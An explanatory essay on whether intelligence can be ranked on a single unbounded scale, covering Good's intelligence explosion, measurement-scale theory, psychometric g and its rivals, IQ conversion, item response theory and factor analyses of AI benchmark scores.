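# Can intelligence be placed on a single scale without an upper limit?

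## What is claimed when intelligence is said to come in levels without end?

Much writing about advanced artificial intelligence treats intelligence as something a creature or machine can have more or less of. In this view, worms have a little, dogs have more, humans have still more, and a future machine might be as far above humans as humans are above dogs. Many writers add that the levels continue upward with no natural stopping place, and that machines could move up them by redesigning themselves. Whether this view is right depends partly on facts about minds and computers. It also depends on the mathematics of ordering and measurement, because "a higher level of intelligence" can mean several things, and the view can be true in some of these senses and false in others.

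The best-known version of the idea comes from the statistician I. J. Good's 1965 paper *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that "can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Since designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design better machines than people can. Good concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would follow and leave human intelligence far behind. He wrote that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need ever make. Quotations often stop there, but the full sentence, which flyingpenguin's blog post *Good 1964* reproduces, adds the condition that the machine must be docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control.

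Good's definition compares the machine with people activity by activity and requires it to do better in every one, without mentioning a scale. The scale comes in with the phrase "even better machines", since "better" could mean better at designing machines, better at everything, or higher on some overall measure. Good's earlier essay, *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (1962), is more explicit about levels. In it he suggested that the main problem was to build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. A machine with the latent intelligence of a baby would then cost many times more, but only a small percentage more would be needed for "the baby Newton and better". Good thought it "odds on" that no ceiling would hold machines below the standard of gifted humans. This prediction that machines can pass people is much weaker than the claim that intelligence has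 no upper limit. In an endnote, Good even raised the possibility that a brain with too many neurons would be impossible to organise, though he found other explanations of human limits more acceptable.

In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) labels three levels. "AI" is at least as intelligent as an average human, "AI+" is more intelligent than the most intelligent human, and "AI++" is at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. Chalmers says these labels make sense only if there is such a thing as intelligence and it can be compared across systems.

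The computer scientist Marcus Hutter (2012) also speaks of levels. In *Can Intelligence Explode?*, he places worms, dogs and humans in ascending order and sees no good argument for putting humans near the top. The philosopher David Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, cites several commentators who doubt that general intelligence is a coherent concept. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares take a position between these views in *Is “intelligence” a simple scalar quantity?*, a page accompanying their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They deny that intelligence is one number but hold that there are levels AI has not reached, since AI could be superior to humans even if there is no single scale.

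Talk of endless levels usually combines four claims:

- The ranking claim: of any two minds, one is more intelligent than the other, or they are equally intelligent.
- The measurement claim: numbers can express how far apart two minds are, as well as which is ahead.
- The no-top claim: above every level of intelligence there is a higher one.
- The climbing claim: a machine can keep moving up, by changing itself or by designing its successor.

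### Ranking minds that are good at different things

A total order is a ranking that covers every pair. People's heights form one, because of any two people, either one is taller or they are the same height. In a partial order, some pairs have no ranking. In ancestry, for example, a grandmother comes before her grandchild, but two cousins are unranked because neither is the other's ancestor.

Abilities easily produce a partial order. Suppose three agents (anything that acts to complete tasks, whether a person, an animal or a program) take tests in three subjects and receive the following invented scores out of 100.

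| Agent | Algebra | Translation | Route-finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 60 | 50 |
| B | 30 | 50 | 40 |
| C | 40 | 90 | 60 |

One agent dominates another when it does at least as well on every task considered and better on at least one. A dominates B, but neither A nor C dominates the other, because A is better at algebra and C is better at the other two tasks.

A and C can be ranked by their average scores, but the ranking depends on how the tasks are weighted. If all three tasks count equally, A averages 66.7 and C averages 63.3. If translation counts for half and the other two tasks for a quarter each, A gets 65 and C gets 70, and the ranking reverses. With weights *w*₁, *w*₂ and *w*₃ for the three columns, A's lead over C is 50*w*₁ − 30*w*₂ − 10*w*₃, which is positive for some weights and negative for others. A's lead over B is 60*w*₁ + 10*w*₂ + 10*w*₃, which is positive for any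 positive weights, so dominance is a much more robust basis for ranking than an average.

But dominance depends on the list of tasks. If someone adds a test of face recognition and B outscores A on it, A no longer dominates B. A longer and more varied list gives a weaker agent more chances to outscore a stronger one on at least one task.

The ranking claim must therefore mean more than that a ranking can be produced. Any set of positive weights turns the table into a total order, and there are infinitely many such sets. A defender of the claim needs either a reason to prefer one weighting or evidence that real minds differ so consistently across tasks that the weights hardly matter. The Legg-Hutter measure, which scores an agent across a vast range of environments and gives simpler ones more weight, is an attempt to justify one weighting.

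### What the numbers mean

Even a complete ranking of minds would not by itself justify calling one "twice as intelligent" as another. The psychologist S. S. Stevens sorted scales by how much information their numbers carry. One of his types is the ordinal scale, whose numbers show only rank. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Measurement in Science* gives the example of the Mohs scale of mineral hardness, which runs from 1 for the softest to 10 for the hardest. The step from 3 to 4 need not match the step from 8 to 9, and squaring every number would lose no information.

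Degrees Celsius form an interval scale, on which differences also have meaning. The gap between 10 and 20 degrees equals the gap between 20 and 30. Ratios are still not meaningful, because the zero is arbitrary. An object at 60 °C is not twice as hot as one at 30 °C, and the ratio changes if the same temperatures are given in Fahrenheit, as 140 and 86. The Kelvin scale starts from a true zero, so it is a ratio scale, like the ordinary scales of length and mass. In kelvins the two objects are at about 333 and 303, so the hotter one is roughly 10% hotter.

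The physicist Norman Campbell thought that order alone was not enough to justify using numbers, while Stevens counted ordering as a form of measurement. For claims about intelligence, it is more useful to ask which type of scale each claim needs. "More intelligent than any human" needs only order. Chalmers's definition of AI++ compares two gaps, from mouse to human and from human to machine, so it needs at least an interval scale. A machine "10% more intelligent" than its designer, or "a thousand times" more intelligent than a person, needs a ratio scale.

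Claims about growth also depend on the type of scale. Thorstad distinguishes absolute growth, on which a rise from 1 to 2 units equals a rise from 2 to 3, from relative growth, on which it equals a rise from 2 to 4. Absolute growth makes sense on an interval scale, but relative growth makes sense only on a ratio scale. If four successive machines score 1, 2, 4 and 8, their progress looks like an explosion. If each score is replaced by the number of doublings needed to reach it, the scores become 0, 1, 2 and 3, and the same progress looks steady. If the scores are merely ordinal, both descriptions are equally good, and there is no fact about whether the growth is explosive or steady.

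Chalmers concedes that if the argument for an intelligence explosion succeeds on one measure, there will almost certainly be a rescaled measure, perhaps a logarithmic one, on which it fails. He proposes considering only measures that agree well enough with intuitive judgements of intelligence. This depends a good deal on intuition, which is probably reliable about whether a human is more intelligent than a mouse but much less reliable about how large the gap is.

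Averaging has the same problem. If the algebra scores in the table are only ordinal, A's 90 could equally be 60, since A would still be first, C second and B third. With equal weights, C would then have a higher average than A, although nobody's performance has changed. Changing scores without changing their order doesn't affect dominance, because dominance depends only on the order within each column.

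None of this rules out a better scale for intelligence than an ordinal one. The Mohs numbers rank minerals by which ones scratch which, without meaningful intervals, but the encyclopedia's *Notes to Measurement in Science* point out that later methods allow hardness to be represented on a ratio scale. Whether intelligence is in a similar position is an empirical question.

### Ceilings and climbing

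A quantity can be measurable and still have a maximum. Hutter imagines a world consisting only of tic-tac-toe games, where the aim is to win or at least not to lose. One could score each player by the share of games it avoids losing against a fixed set of opponents. This score has a true zero and meaningful ratios. But tic-tac-toe has optimal strategies, and no player can do better than one who follows them, however fast it thinks. In such a world the ranking and measurement claims are true, but the no-top claim is false.

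The claim that intelligence has no highest level is about how agents are ordered, so the size of their scores does not settle it. Hutter notes that if a score *I* runs up to 1, the formula 1/(1 − *I*) turns it into a score that runs to infinity. This relabelling cannot remove a ceiling, because the best strategy is still the best. A score that stays below 1 also need not imply a highest level. If agents can score 0.9, 0.99, 0.999 and so on, but never 1, every agent has another above it.

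Even if there is no highest level, a given machine may be unable to reach a higher one. Chalmers lists several ways this could happen. Humans might not be intelligent enough to build anything more intelligent than themselves. Gradual improvement might reach a local maximum, a design that no small change improves even though much better designs exist. Or returns might diminish, so that a 10% gain in intelligence leads to a 5% gain in the next generation, then 2.5%, and so on.

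In the last case, the gain halves with each generation, so intelligence relative to the first designer is 1.1 times 1.05 times 1.025 and so on, which approaches about 1.21. Every generation is more intelligent than the one before, but none is more than 22% more intelligent than that designer. The climbing claim is therefore true here if it means only that improvement never stops, but false if it means that machines will eventually pass any given level. Good's explosion needs something much closer to the stronger reading. Chalmers regards diminishing returns as perhaps the most serious obstacle of this type, but suspects that a 10% gain would more likely lead to a larger gain in the next generation.

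Machines could also improve without end even if there were a highest level, provided they approached it but never reached it. Endless improvement does not require the ranking claim either. If each machine dominates its predecessor on some list of tasks, the machines keep improving, even if many other minds cannot be compared with any of them. Showing that intelligence is not a total order therefore does not by itself show that machines cannot keep improving.

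### Minds as programs

Arguments about ceilings and self-improvement often use theorems from the theory of computation. Applying them requires treating a mind as a program, or at least as something a program could imitate. Hutter, for example, assumes that a Turing machine could calculate everything in nature, including the human mind.

Alan Turing described Turing machines in 1936. *Turing Machines* (De Mol, 2018) calls them "simple abstract computational devices" for studying the extent and limits of computation. Such a machine has an unlimited tape divided into squares, a head that reads and writes one symbol at a time, and a finite list of instructions. For example, a very small machine adds 1 to a number written as a row of strokes, turning three strokes into four. It needs two instructions: move right if the square has a stroke, and write a stroke and stop if the square is blank.

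A function is computable if some Turing machine produces the correct output for every input after a finite number of steps. Doubling a whole number is a computable function. The definition sets no time limit, so a function can be computable even if working it out would take longer than the age of the universe.

A universal machine is a Turing machine that can imitate all the others. It takes a description of another machine and its input, and produces the output that machine would produce. A laptop running the software of an old games console does something similar. Once someone has chosen a universal machine as the reference machine, every program for it has a definite length in bits.

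The Kolmogorov complexity of a string of symbols *x*, written K(*x*), measures how complicated the string is by the length in bits of the shortest program that outputs *x* on the reference machine. A string that repeats "01" a million times has low complexity, because a short program can print it. Two million coin tosses, recorded as 0s and 1s, will almost certainly have a complexity close to two million bits, because there are few short programs. There are 2ⁿ strings of *n* bits but fewer than 2ⁿ⁻¹⁰ programs shorter than *n* − 10 bits, so fewer than one string in a thousand has a program that saves more than ten bits.

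K(*x*) depends on the choice of reference machine, but switching to another universal machine changes it by at most a fixed number of bits, roughly the length of a program that translates between the two machines. This hardly matters for long strings, but for short ones the fixed number can be larger than the complexity itself, so which of two strings is simpler may depend on the machine.

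## Do human intelligence tests measure a single quantity?

Psychologists have compared people's mental abilities for more than a century, so humans offer the best evidence on whether some minds outperform others consistently enough across tasks that the weight given to each task hardly matters.

In *"General Intelligence," Objectively Determined and Measured* (1904), the English psychologist Charles Spearman compared schoolchildren's performance in several subjects and their ability to tell musical pitches apart. Each measure correlated positively with every other, meaning that children who scored higher on one tended to score higher on the others. A correlation runs from −1 to 1, where 0 means that two scores have no tendency to rise together and 1 means that they rise together perfectly. Psychologists call a pattern of all-positive correlations the positive manifold.

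| | Classics | French | English | Maths | Pitch | Loading on g |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classics | – | | | | | 0.96 |
| French | 0.83 | – | | | | 0.88 |
| English | 0.78 | 0.67 | – | | | 0.80 |
| Maths | 0.70 | 0.67 | 0.64 | – | | 0.75 |
| Pitch | 0.66 | 0.65 | 0.54 | 0.45 | – | 0.67 |
| Music | 0.63 | 0.57 | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.40 | 0.65 |

The last column comes from factor analysis, a method for summarising a table of correlations. The analyst assumes that each score is the sum of two parts, one reflecting a factor common to all the tests and one specific to that test. A test's loading is its correlation with the common factor, which is Spearman's g. If the specific parts are unrelated, the correlation between two tests should equal the product of their loadings, so the analyst looks for loadings whose products come closest to the correlations in the table. For French and music, the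 product is 0.88 × 0.65 = 0.57, which matches the observed correlation. For maths and pitch, it is 0.50, compared with an observed 0.45.

Squaring a test's loading gives the proportion of its variance (the spread of its scores) that it shares with g. This is 92% for classics, 42% for music, and 63% on average across all six measures. The average is usually lower for broader sets of tests. *Individual Differences in Attention and Intelligence* puts the typical figure at 40 to 60%. *Analysis of rare coding variants in schizophrenia-associated genes and generalised cognition* found 38.9% for four short tests taken by 76,783 people in UK Biobank, a large health study of British volunteers.

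The positive manifold makes it much more common for one person to dominate another, meaning to score higher on every test, but most pairs of people still can't be ranked this way. Suppose ten tests all correlate at 0.5, which makes g's share 50%, and scores follow a normal (bell-shaped) curve. The chance that one of two randomly chosen people beats the other on all ten is then 2/11, or about 18%, compared with 1 in 512 if the tests were unrelated. Someone wins every test only if their general advantage exceeds their largest test-specific disadvantage. That makes the general advantage the largest of eleven random quantities with the same distribution, which happens one time in eleven, and the chance doubles because either person could be the winner. With forty tests that correlate at 0.5, it falls to about 5%.

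### The case for a general factor

Hundreds of studies have found the positive manifold, the tendency of people who do well on one mental test to do well on others. Kovacs and Conway (2016), in *Process Overlap Theory*, call it perhaps the most replicated result in psychology, although they reject the idea that a general ability, g, causes it. In 1938 the psychologist Louis Thurstone proposed several separate abilities in place of g, but these also turned out to correlate with one another. Most researchers now use a hierarchy, with g at the top, broad abilities such as reasoning and memory below it, and narrow skills at the bottom. According to *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025), nearly all major IQ tests have adopted a version of this hierarchy, the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory.

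Different sets of tests also yield nearly the same g. In *Just one g* (2004), Johnson, Bouchard and colleagues gave 436 adults 42 tests from three separately developed batteries. Most of the adults were twins who had grown up apart or the twins' relatives and spouses. One battery emphasised verbal knowledge and inductive reasoning, another emphasised visual patterns, and the third was more balanced. They extracted a g factor from each battery, and the three factors correlated at 0.99, 0.99 and 1.00. A model with one g for all three batteries fitted the data about as well as a model with three. *Still just 1 g* (2008) repeated the result with five batteries.

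This partly answers the problem of weights, because g would be an artefact of the test maker's choices if it changed with every new set of tests. Weights within a single battery also matter little. Johnson and colleagues cite a theorem by the statistician Samuel Wilks showing that when many tests all correlate positively, totals using different positive weights become almost interchangeable. But even if two totals correlate at 0.95, about one in ten random pairs of people will change places between them.

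The scores also predict school achievement, job performance, income, health and length of life, according to *Individual Differences in Attention and Intelligence*. This makes the general factor a useful summary, but it need not correspond to a single thing in the mind. Socioeconomic status also predicts health, even though it combines education, income and occupation.

### Correlations without a general ability

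In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, Krakauer (2026) distinguishes psychometric g, a statistical regularity in test scores, from psychological g, a single capacity that causes the regularity. Factor analysis establishes only psychometric g. Kovacs and Conway point out that any table of all-positive correlations mathematically yields a general factor, so finding one adds no evidence beyond the correlations themselves.

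The psychologist Godfrey Thomson showed in 1916 that mental tests can all correlate positively without a general ability. In a simple example, each person either has or lacks each of 100 independent mental elements. Each test draws on 50 of these elements at random, and a person's score is the number of those 50 they have. Any two tests share about 25 elements, so they correlate at about 25/50, or 0.5. Factor analysis then gives each test a loading of about 0.71 on g and attributes half the variance to g, as in real data, even though no element is used in every test.

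Tests in this model can also draw on different shares of the elements. If one test uses a fraction *p* and another a fraction *q*, they correlate at about √(*pq*). With 92% for classics and 42% for music, this gives 0.62, close to Spearman's 0.63. In this model, the g that factor analysis finds is the total number of elements a person has. Any broad battery estimates that total, so Thomson's model also accounts for the agreement between batteries that Johnson and colleagues found. It also implies a ceiling, because there are only 100 elements.

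Van der Maas, Dolan and colleagues, in *A Dynamical Model of General Intelligence* (2006), offer a different explanation, called mutualism. In their model abilities start out unrelated and help one another grow, as when a better memory makes it easier to learn strategies and better strategies make memory more efficient. They borrow the mathematics from ecology:

d*x*ᵢ/d*t* = *a*ᵢ*x*ᵢ(1 − *x*ᵢ/*K*ᵢ) + *a*ᵢ Σⱼ *M*ᵢⱼ*x*ⱼ*x*ᵢ/*K*ᵢ

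Here *x*ᵢ is the level of ability *i*, *a*ᵢ sets how fast it grows, *K*ᵢ is the limit it would reach alone, and *M*ᵢⱼ is how strongly ability *j* raises it. Growth stops when *x*ᵢ = *K*ᵢ + Σⱼ *M*ᵢⱼ*x*ⱼ, so each ability ends at its own limit plus a contribution from all the others.

Van der Maas and colleagues simulated 1,000 people with 16 abilities each. The limits averaged 3 and were uncorrelated, and every *M*ᵢⱼ was 0.05. Abilities settled at an average of about 12, since 3 + 15 × 0.05 × 12 = 12. They correlated at close to 0.5, and a single factor fitted the data well. When the researchers set the help to zero, the correlations disappeared. Two simulated people can have the same g, one because of high limits in memory and the other because of high limits in language. The model also fits an old finding that test performance in the first three years of life barely predicts performance at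 18, since the correlations take time to build up. With *M*ᵢⱼ above 1/15 the abilities would grow without bound, but the researchers treat this as unrealistic.

Kovacs and Conway's process overlap theory is closer to Thomson's. They propose that most test questions need both specific skills, such as verbal or spatial ones, and executive processes, such as keeping a goal in mind and ignoring distractions. Strength in one domain cannot make up for failure in another, so the chance of a right answer is the product of the chances of meeting each demand. Many kinds of test need the same executive processes, so weakness in those processes lowers scores on all of them. In this theory, no single ability produces the correlations between tests, and g is a consequence of those correlations, like an index.

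### The reply that g is a real cause

Van der Maas and colleagues summarise three objections to Thomson's model from Arthur Jensen and Hans Eysenck, two psychologists who defended g. Some very narrow tests have high g loadings, although under the model they should draw on few elements. Some tests that seem unrelated correlate strongly, while two similar tests, repeating digits forwards and repeating them backwards, correlate only modestly. And brain damage sometimes destroys one specific ability, whereas damage to widely shared elements should impair nearly everything. These objections count more against Thomson's random sampling than against the general idea that tests draw on overlapping elements. *Network Models for Cognitive Development and Intelligence* still describes sampling as hard to dismiss, because a test that measures only one thing seems impossible to build.

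Evidence from brain damage is also a problem for g. If people used one general ability for both vocabulary and mental rotation, an injury should not ruin one and spare the other, yet some injuries do. Defenders of g can answer that the damage affects specific abilities lower in the hierarchy. Jensen also held that g reflects a property that affects all mental processes, such as the speed of mental operations, and is not itself a mental process. Such a property could be real without having its own place in the brain. But the candidates so far explain only part of g. Kovacs and Conway cite as promising the condition of the brain's white matter, the fibres that connect its regions, which accounts for about 10% of the variance in g.

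Average IQ scores rose through much of the twentieth century, a trend known as the Flynn effect. Scores on tests of reasoning with abstract patterns rose by as much as 15 points per generation, while scores for vocabulary and mental arithmetic rose by only 2 or 3 points in half a century. A rise in one general ability should have lifted all of these scores. Some defenders of g reply that the gains were in specific abilities and left g unchanged, but this is disputed.

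More data of the usual kind probably won't settle the matter. Kovacs and Conway quote a mathematical comparison of g models with sampling models, which concluded that "there is no statistical means of distinguishing between the two". A single cause could explain the positive manifold but isn't necessary to explain it.

Work from 2025 and 2026 has not settled the question. *EEG Correlates of Verbal and Perceptual Reasoning* (2026) treats it as an open question whether g has a common basis in the brain. *Beyond Structure and Change* (2026) warns against treating a factor found by comparing people as the mechanism of development within each person. It distinguishes the common factor in people's current abilities, the common factor in how those abilities change, and whatever drives the changes in an individual. In *More than “just 1 g”?*, Sarraf, Woodley of Menie and colleagues (2026) propose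 two general factors, a causal one that they link to reasoning and a summary one that they link to acquired knowledge. The summary factor is weak but still distinguishable in their genetic analysis, so their proposal is best read as a hypothesis.

Whether g is a cause of test scores or a summary of them may not matter much for ranking people, because a summary can rank them too. It matters more for claims about minds beyond the human range. If g came from one adjustable property, such as processing speed, increasing that property might raise every ability at once. If g comes from the way human abilities overlap or develop together, there is less reason to expect the same pattern in a mind built differently. Whether AI systems' benchmark scores show a similar factor has to be tested separately.

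### Weaker correlations among high scorers

Spearman noticed that g explains less of the variation in test scores among people of high ability than among people of low ability. He called this a "law of diminishing returns". It concerns how strongly abilities correlate, and is different from the diminishing returns to self-improvement that Chalmers discusses. Kovacs and Conway report that g also explains less in countries that score higher on international tests. Correlations between tests also weakened as average scores rose over the generations. These comparisons need care, because selecting people with similar scores can by itself lower correlations.

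Process overlap theory offers an explanation. Suppose answering a question correctly requires meeting one executive demand and one verbal demand, and that two people have chances of 0.6 and 0.9 of meeting the verbal one. If both have a 0.3 chance of meeting the executive demand, their chances of answering correctly are 0.18 and 0.27, a gap of 0.09. If both have a 0.95 chance, the figures are 0.57 and 0.855, and the gap grows to 0.285. As people become more likely to meet the executive demands that tests share, specific strengths such as verbal skill account for more of the differences between them.

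An experiment by the psychologist John Duncan suggests that such a bottleneck exists. Participants watched two streams of letters and digits and read out the letters from one of them, until a sign told them which stream to follow from then on. Some ignored the sign, although they could repeat the instructions correctly afterwards. This was almost universal among people more than one standard deviation below average on a reasoning test, and very rare among people above average. (The standard deviation is the usual measure of how widely scores spread around their mean.)

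If the trend continues at higher levels of ability, a single number would be less and less informative about what the most able people can do. That would weaken the ranking claim at the top of the human range, where talk of superhuman levels begins, but it wouldn't show that abilities stop improving there.

### What an IQ score means

Modern IQ scores are converted ranks rather than measured amounts. A test maker gives the questions to a representative sample of the population and ranks the results within each age group. It then converts each rank to the point on a normal curve with the same share of people below it. By convention, the curve has a mean of 100 and, on most tests, a standard deviation of 15. Someone who does better than 84% of people therefore scores 115, and someone who does better than 97.7% scores 130. IQs follow a bell curve because the conversion puts them on one, so the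 shape is not evidence of how ability itself is distributed.

Equal gaps in IQ are equal distances along this curve, but not necessarily equal differences in ability. In the terms of the previous section, the procedure guarantees only an ordinal scale. An IQ of 140 also doesn't mean twice as much intelligence as an IQ of 70, because zero is just the point 6.67 standard deviations below the mean.

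A score of 200 lies 100 points above the mean. On a normal curve, about one person in 76 billion would score that high. With roughly eight billion people alive, the expected top score in the world would be about 195. These figures extrapolate far beyond the data. Even a score of 160 corresponds to about one person in 31,600, and a sample of a few thousand people cannot show directly what performance is that rare. Many older reports of scores near 200 come from a different formula, which divided a child's "mental age" by the child's actual age and multiplied by 100. Under that formula, a five-year-old who performed like a typical ten-year-old scored 200.

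An IQ of 10,000 would be 660 standard deviations above the mean. Taken literally, the normal curve puts about one person in 10⁹⁴⁵⁹³ at that level. No possible population is large enough for someone to hold that rank, and the score corresponds to no observed performance. If a machine beat every human on a test, it would rank above everyone, and converting that rank to an IQ would give no particular finite score. The machine might still be enormously more capable than people, but IQ could not measure by how much.

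### Whether ability is a quantity at all

Measuring ability itself, rather than ranking people by it, assumes that ability is a quantity. The Australian psychologist Joel Michell has argued since the 1990s that psychologists have not shown this. In his view, an attribute is a quantity only if its differences add as lengths do, so that the difference between A and B plus the difference between B and C equals the difference between A and C. Whether an attribute meets this condition is an empirical question. Michell argues that psychologists mostly skipped it, partly by adopting Stevens's broad definition of measurement as assigning numbers according to a rule. An ability could have ordered levels without being a quantity. For example, arithmetic is more advanced than counting, and algebra is more advanced than arithmetic, but the two steps may not be amounts of the same thing.

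This objection applies to both g and its rivals. Van der Maas and colleagues acknowledge that mental processes cannot be counted the way animals can, and they use test scores, the standard substitute. *On the universal definition of intelligence* (Chen, 2026) draws on the philosopher Rudolf Carnap's distinction between classificatory, comparative and quantitative concepts. "More intelligent" is a comparative concept, and making it quantitative takes further work.

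One reply to Michell's demand is that psychologists can use real data to test for quantity without laying abilities end to end. In 1964 the psychologist R. Duncan Luce and the statistician John Tukey set out a method for this called additive conjoint measurement. Suppose Ann does as well on hard questions as Ben does on medium ones, and Ben does as well on hard questions as Carl does on medium ones. The gap in ability between Ann and Ben then offsets the same difference in difficulty as the gap between Ben and Carl, so the two gaps count as equal. If comparing medium with easy questions gives unequal gaps, the data don't fit an additive structure.

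Supporters of the Rasch model, which the Danish mathematician Georg Rasch developed for analysing tests, often reply similarly that it gives differences in ability a definite meaning. In this model, the logarithm of the odds of a correct answer equals the person's ability minus the question's difficulty. If the model holds, one extra unit of ability multiplies the odds by about 2.7 on every question. Michell thinks a good fit is not enough, because it can leave open whether the underlying attribute is a quantity or can only be ranked. The scale also covers only the kinds of question that fit the model, and it cannot place a machine that answers all of them correctly. A higher ability always fits a perfect record better, so the best estimate is infinite even if the questions are easy.

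## Do AI systems' test scores fall on one scale?

AI developers test their models on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks with a scoring rule. Many models have taken the same benchmarks, so researchers can look for a general factor in their scores as Spearman did with schoolchildren, treating models like the children and benchmarks like the school subjects.

Krakauer analysed the scores of 39 language models, released between February 2019 and December 2025, on 14 benchmarks. More than half of the possible scores were missing, so the main analysis covers the 19 models with scores on all of five benchmarks. These were MMLU (multiple-choice questions on academic subjects), GSM8K (school arithmetic problems), MATH (competition mathematics), HumanEval (short programming tasks) and GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science). Krakauer used principal component analysis, which finds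 the weighted total that captures the most variance in the scores. This total, the first component, weighted the five benchmarks nearly equally and accounted for 90% of the variance, compared with 40 to 60% for g, the general factor in people's test scores.

A share of 90% on five tests corresponds to an average correlation of about 0.875. If the scores followed a normal curve, one of two randomly chosen models would beat the other on all five tests about two-thirds of the time, compared with one time in sixteen if the tests were unrelated. The ranking claim is therefore closer to true for these models than for people. But for about a third of the pairs, the ranking would still depend on how the tests were weighted, even with only five tests.

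In an earlier and much larger study, Ilić and Gignac (2024) found a weaker general factor, which accounted for about 66% of the variance in 591 models' scores on 12 benchmarks. They preferred to call it "achievement" rather than intelligence, because the scores looked more like acquired knowledge than an ability to reason about new problems.

Krakauer also split the models by release date, using the four benchmarks other than GPQA Diamond.

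| Period | Number of models | Variance in the first component |
|---|---|---|
| February 2019 to February 2023 | 3 | 79% |
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 92% |
| April to September 2024 | 7 | 80% |
| From September 2024 | 4 | 64% |

The last period begins with reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1, which work through a problem at length before answering. Krakauer suggests that models had begun to specialise, but the first component's 64% share of the variance comes from only four models, too few for the significance test that Krakauer applied to the two middle periods. The share is also close to chance, because random scores for four models on four benchmarks would give a first component with about 60% of the variance on average. When Krakauer pools all 22 models, the share is 93%.

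The fall from 92% to 80% has better support, though it compares eight models with seven. It could be due to specialisation, or to the best models approaching full marks on the older benchmarks. Once most models answer nearly everything correctly, the remaining differences are small and partly due to chance, so correlations weaken even if no model has specialised.

Krakauer finds further evidence of specialisation by subtracting the first component and correlating what remains. Seven of the ten correlations between the five benchmarks are then negative, with an average of −0.24, and Krakauer concludes that gains in one ability come at the expense of others. But the subtraction itself produces most of this pattern. Because the weights are nearly equal, each model's five leftover scores add up to almost zero, and five such quantities must correlate at about −1/4 on average. MATH still correlates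 positively with GPQA Diamond, and GSM8K with HumanEval. These correlations are more informative, because they suggest separate groups for difficult reasoning and routine execution.

### Why models' scores rise together

Benchmark scores can be positively correlated across models for some reasons that don't apply to people, and the most obvious is release order. Suppose release date accounts for 60% of the variance on each of five benchmarks, and the differences between models released in the same month are independent across benchmarks. Any two benchmarks then correlate at 0.6, and the first principal component accounts for (1 + 4 × 0.6)/5 = 68% of the variance. But a model that is ahead of its time on one benchmark is no more likely than any other to be ahead on the rest. A psychologist who tested children aged five to fifteen as one group would find a similar pattern, because older children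 do better at almost everything.

In Krakauer's data, release date accounts for 47% to 72% of the variance in scores, depending on the benchmark. After Krakauer removed a straight-line trend from each set of scores, the first component still accounted for 77% of the remaining variance. Release date therefore inflates the first component but doesn't fully explain it.

The effect of scale is harder to remove, because developers often release large and small versions of a model at the same time. The large one, trained with more computation, usually does better on most tests. Models also learn from overlapping collections of text, mostly from the internet. A better collection can improve answers about history, chemistry and programming at once, without any change in how the model works. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models using each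 year's published methods and text collections from 2019 to 2025. Better data reduced the computation needed for a given result by a factor of 12, and better model designs and training methods reduced it by a factor of 3.7. Developers also know the main benchmarks and try to do well on them, so a lab with more resources can raise several scores separately.

The general factor among models therefore resembles years of schooling. It predicts results in many subjects, but it need not be an ability that a model uses in each. Thomson's explanation of g is easy to apply to models, with each benchmark drawing on a different sample of the skills that training has produced. The factor is still useful for ranking models built in similar ways, but it is weaker evidence about a model built in a new way, since the correlations may come from what current models have in common.

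### Turning many benchmarks into one number

Several organisations publish a single capability score for each model. A simple average of benchmark results has two drawbacks, which are that most models have taken only some of the tests and that easy tests stop separating the best models. Item response theory, which psychologists developed for exams, deals with both. It assumes that the probability of a correct answer follows the curve

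P(correct) = 1/(1 + exp(−*a*(*θ* − *b*)))

where *θ* is the model's ability, *b* is the difficulty of the question and *a* is how sharply the question separates weaker models from stronger ones. If *θ* equals *b*, the probability is one half. The Rasch model is the version in which *a* is the same for every question.

Take three invented benchmarks with *a* = 1 and difficulties of 0, 3 and 9. The formula predicts these scores:

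| Ability *θ* | Easy (*b* = 0) | Medium (*b* = 3) | Hard (*b* = 9) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 5% | 0.01% |
| 2 | 88% | 27% | 0.1% |
| 4 | 98% | 73% | 0.7% |
| 6 | 99.8% | 95% | 5% |
| 8 | 99.97% | 99.3% | 27% |

To estimate a model's ability, an analyst works backwards from its scores. A score of 88% on the easy benchmark gives *θ* = ln(0.88/0.12), or about 2. A score of 27% on the medium one gives 3 + ln(0.27/0.73), also about 2. The analyst can therefore compare two models that took different tests, as long as other models' scores connect the tests.

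The ability scale has no upper limit because the curve approaches 100% without reaching it, so a higher *θ* always predicts a slightly better score. This follows from the formula, whatever the models are like, and even a perfect record at tic-tac-toe would give an infinite ability estimate.

The formula also assumes that one number can describe a model's ability. Suppose another model scores 60% on both the easy and the medium benchmark. Its ability would be estimated at 0.4 from the easy test alone and 3.4 from the medium test alone. If the tests have equally many questions, the standard method gives it about 2.2, just above the model that scored 88% and 27%. The method produces a single ranking even if the models have quite different strengths, so having an index doesn't show that ability is one-dimensional. Evidence for that has to come from how well the curve fits the scores, or from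 factor studies like Krakauer's.

The research group Epoch AI uses a version of this method for its Epoch Capabilities Index, with a model's overall score on a benchmark in place of the answer to one question. It fixed the scale by giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet a score of 130 and GPT-5 a score of 150. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports capability scores, apparently from this index, of 127 for OpenAI's GPT-4o and 149 for its reasoning model o3. The scale's zero is as arbitrary as that of degrees Celsius, so these scores don't mean that o3 is 17% more capable than GPT-4o.

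The testing company Artificial Analysis instead takes a weighted average of percentage scores for its Intelligence Index. An average of percentages cannot exceed 100, so the company must add harder tests as models improve, and scores from different versions are not directly comparable. The other index has no such limit, although both summarise largely the same kind of evidence about the same models.

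### Measuring ability in hours

METR, a nonprofit organisation that evaluates AI models, uses a more familiar unit, time. It times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and estimates the length of task that a model completes in half of its attempts, which it calls the model's time horizon. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) put the horizon of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 at about five hours and that of Claude Opus 4.6, which followed two and a half months later, at about 12 hours. From 2019 through 2025, horizons doubled a little less than twice a year.

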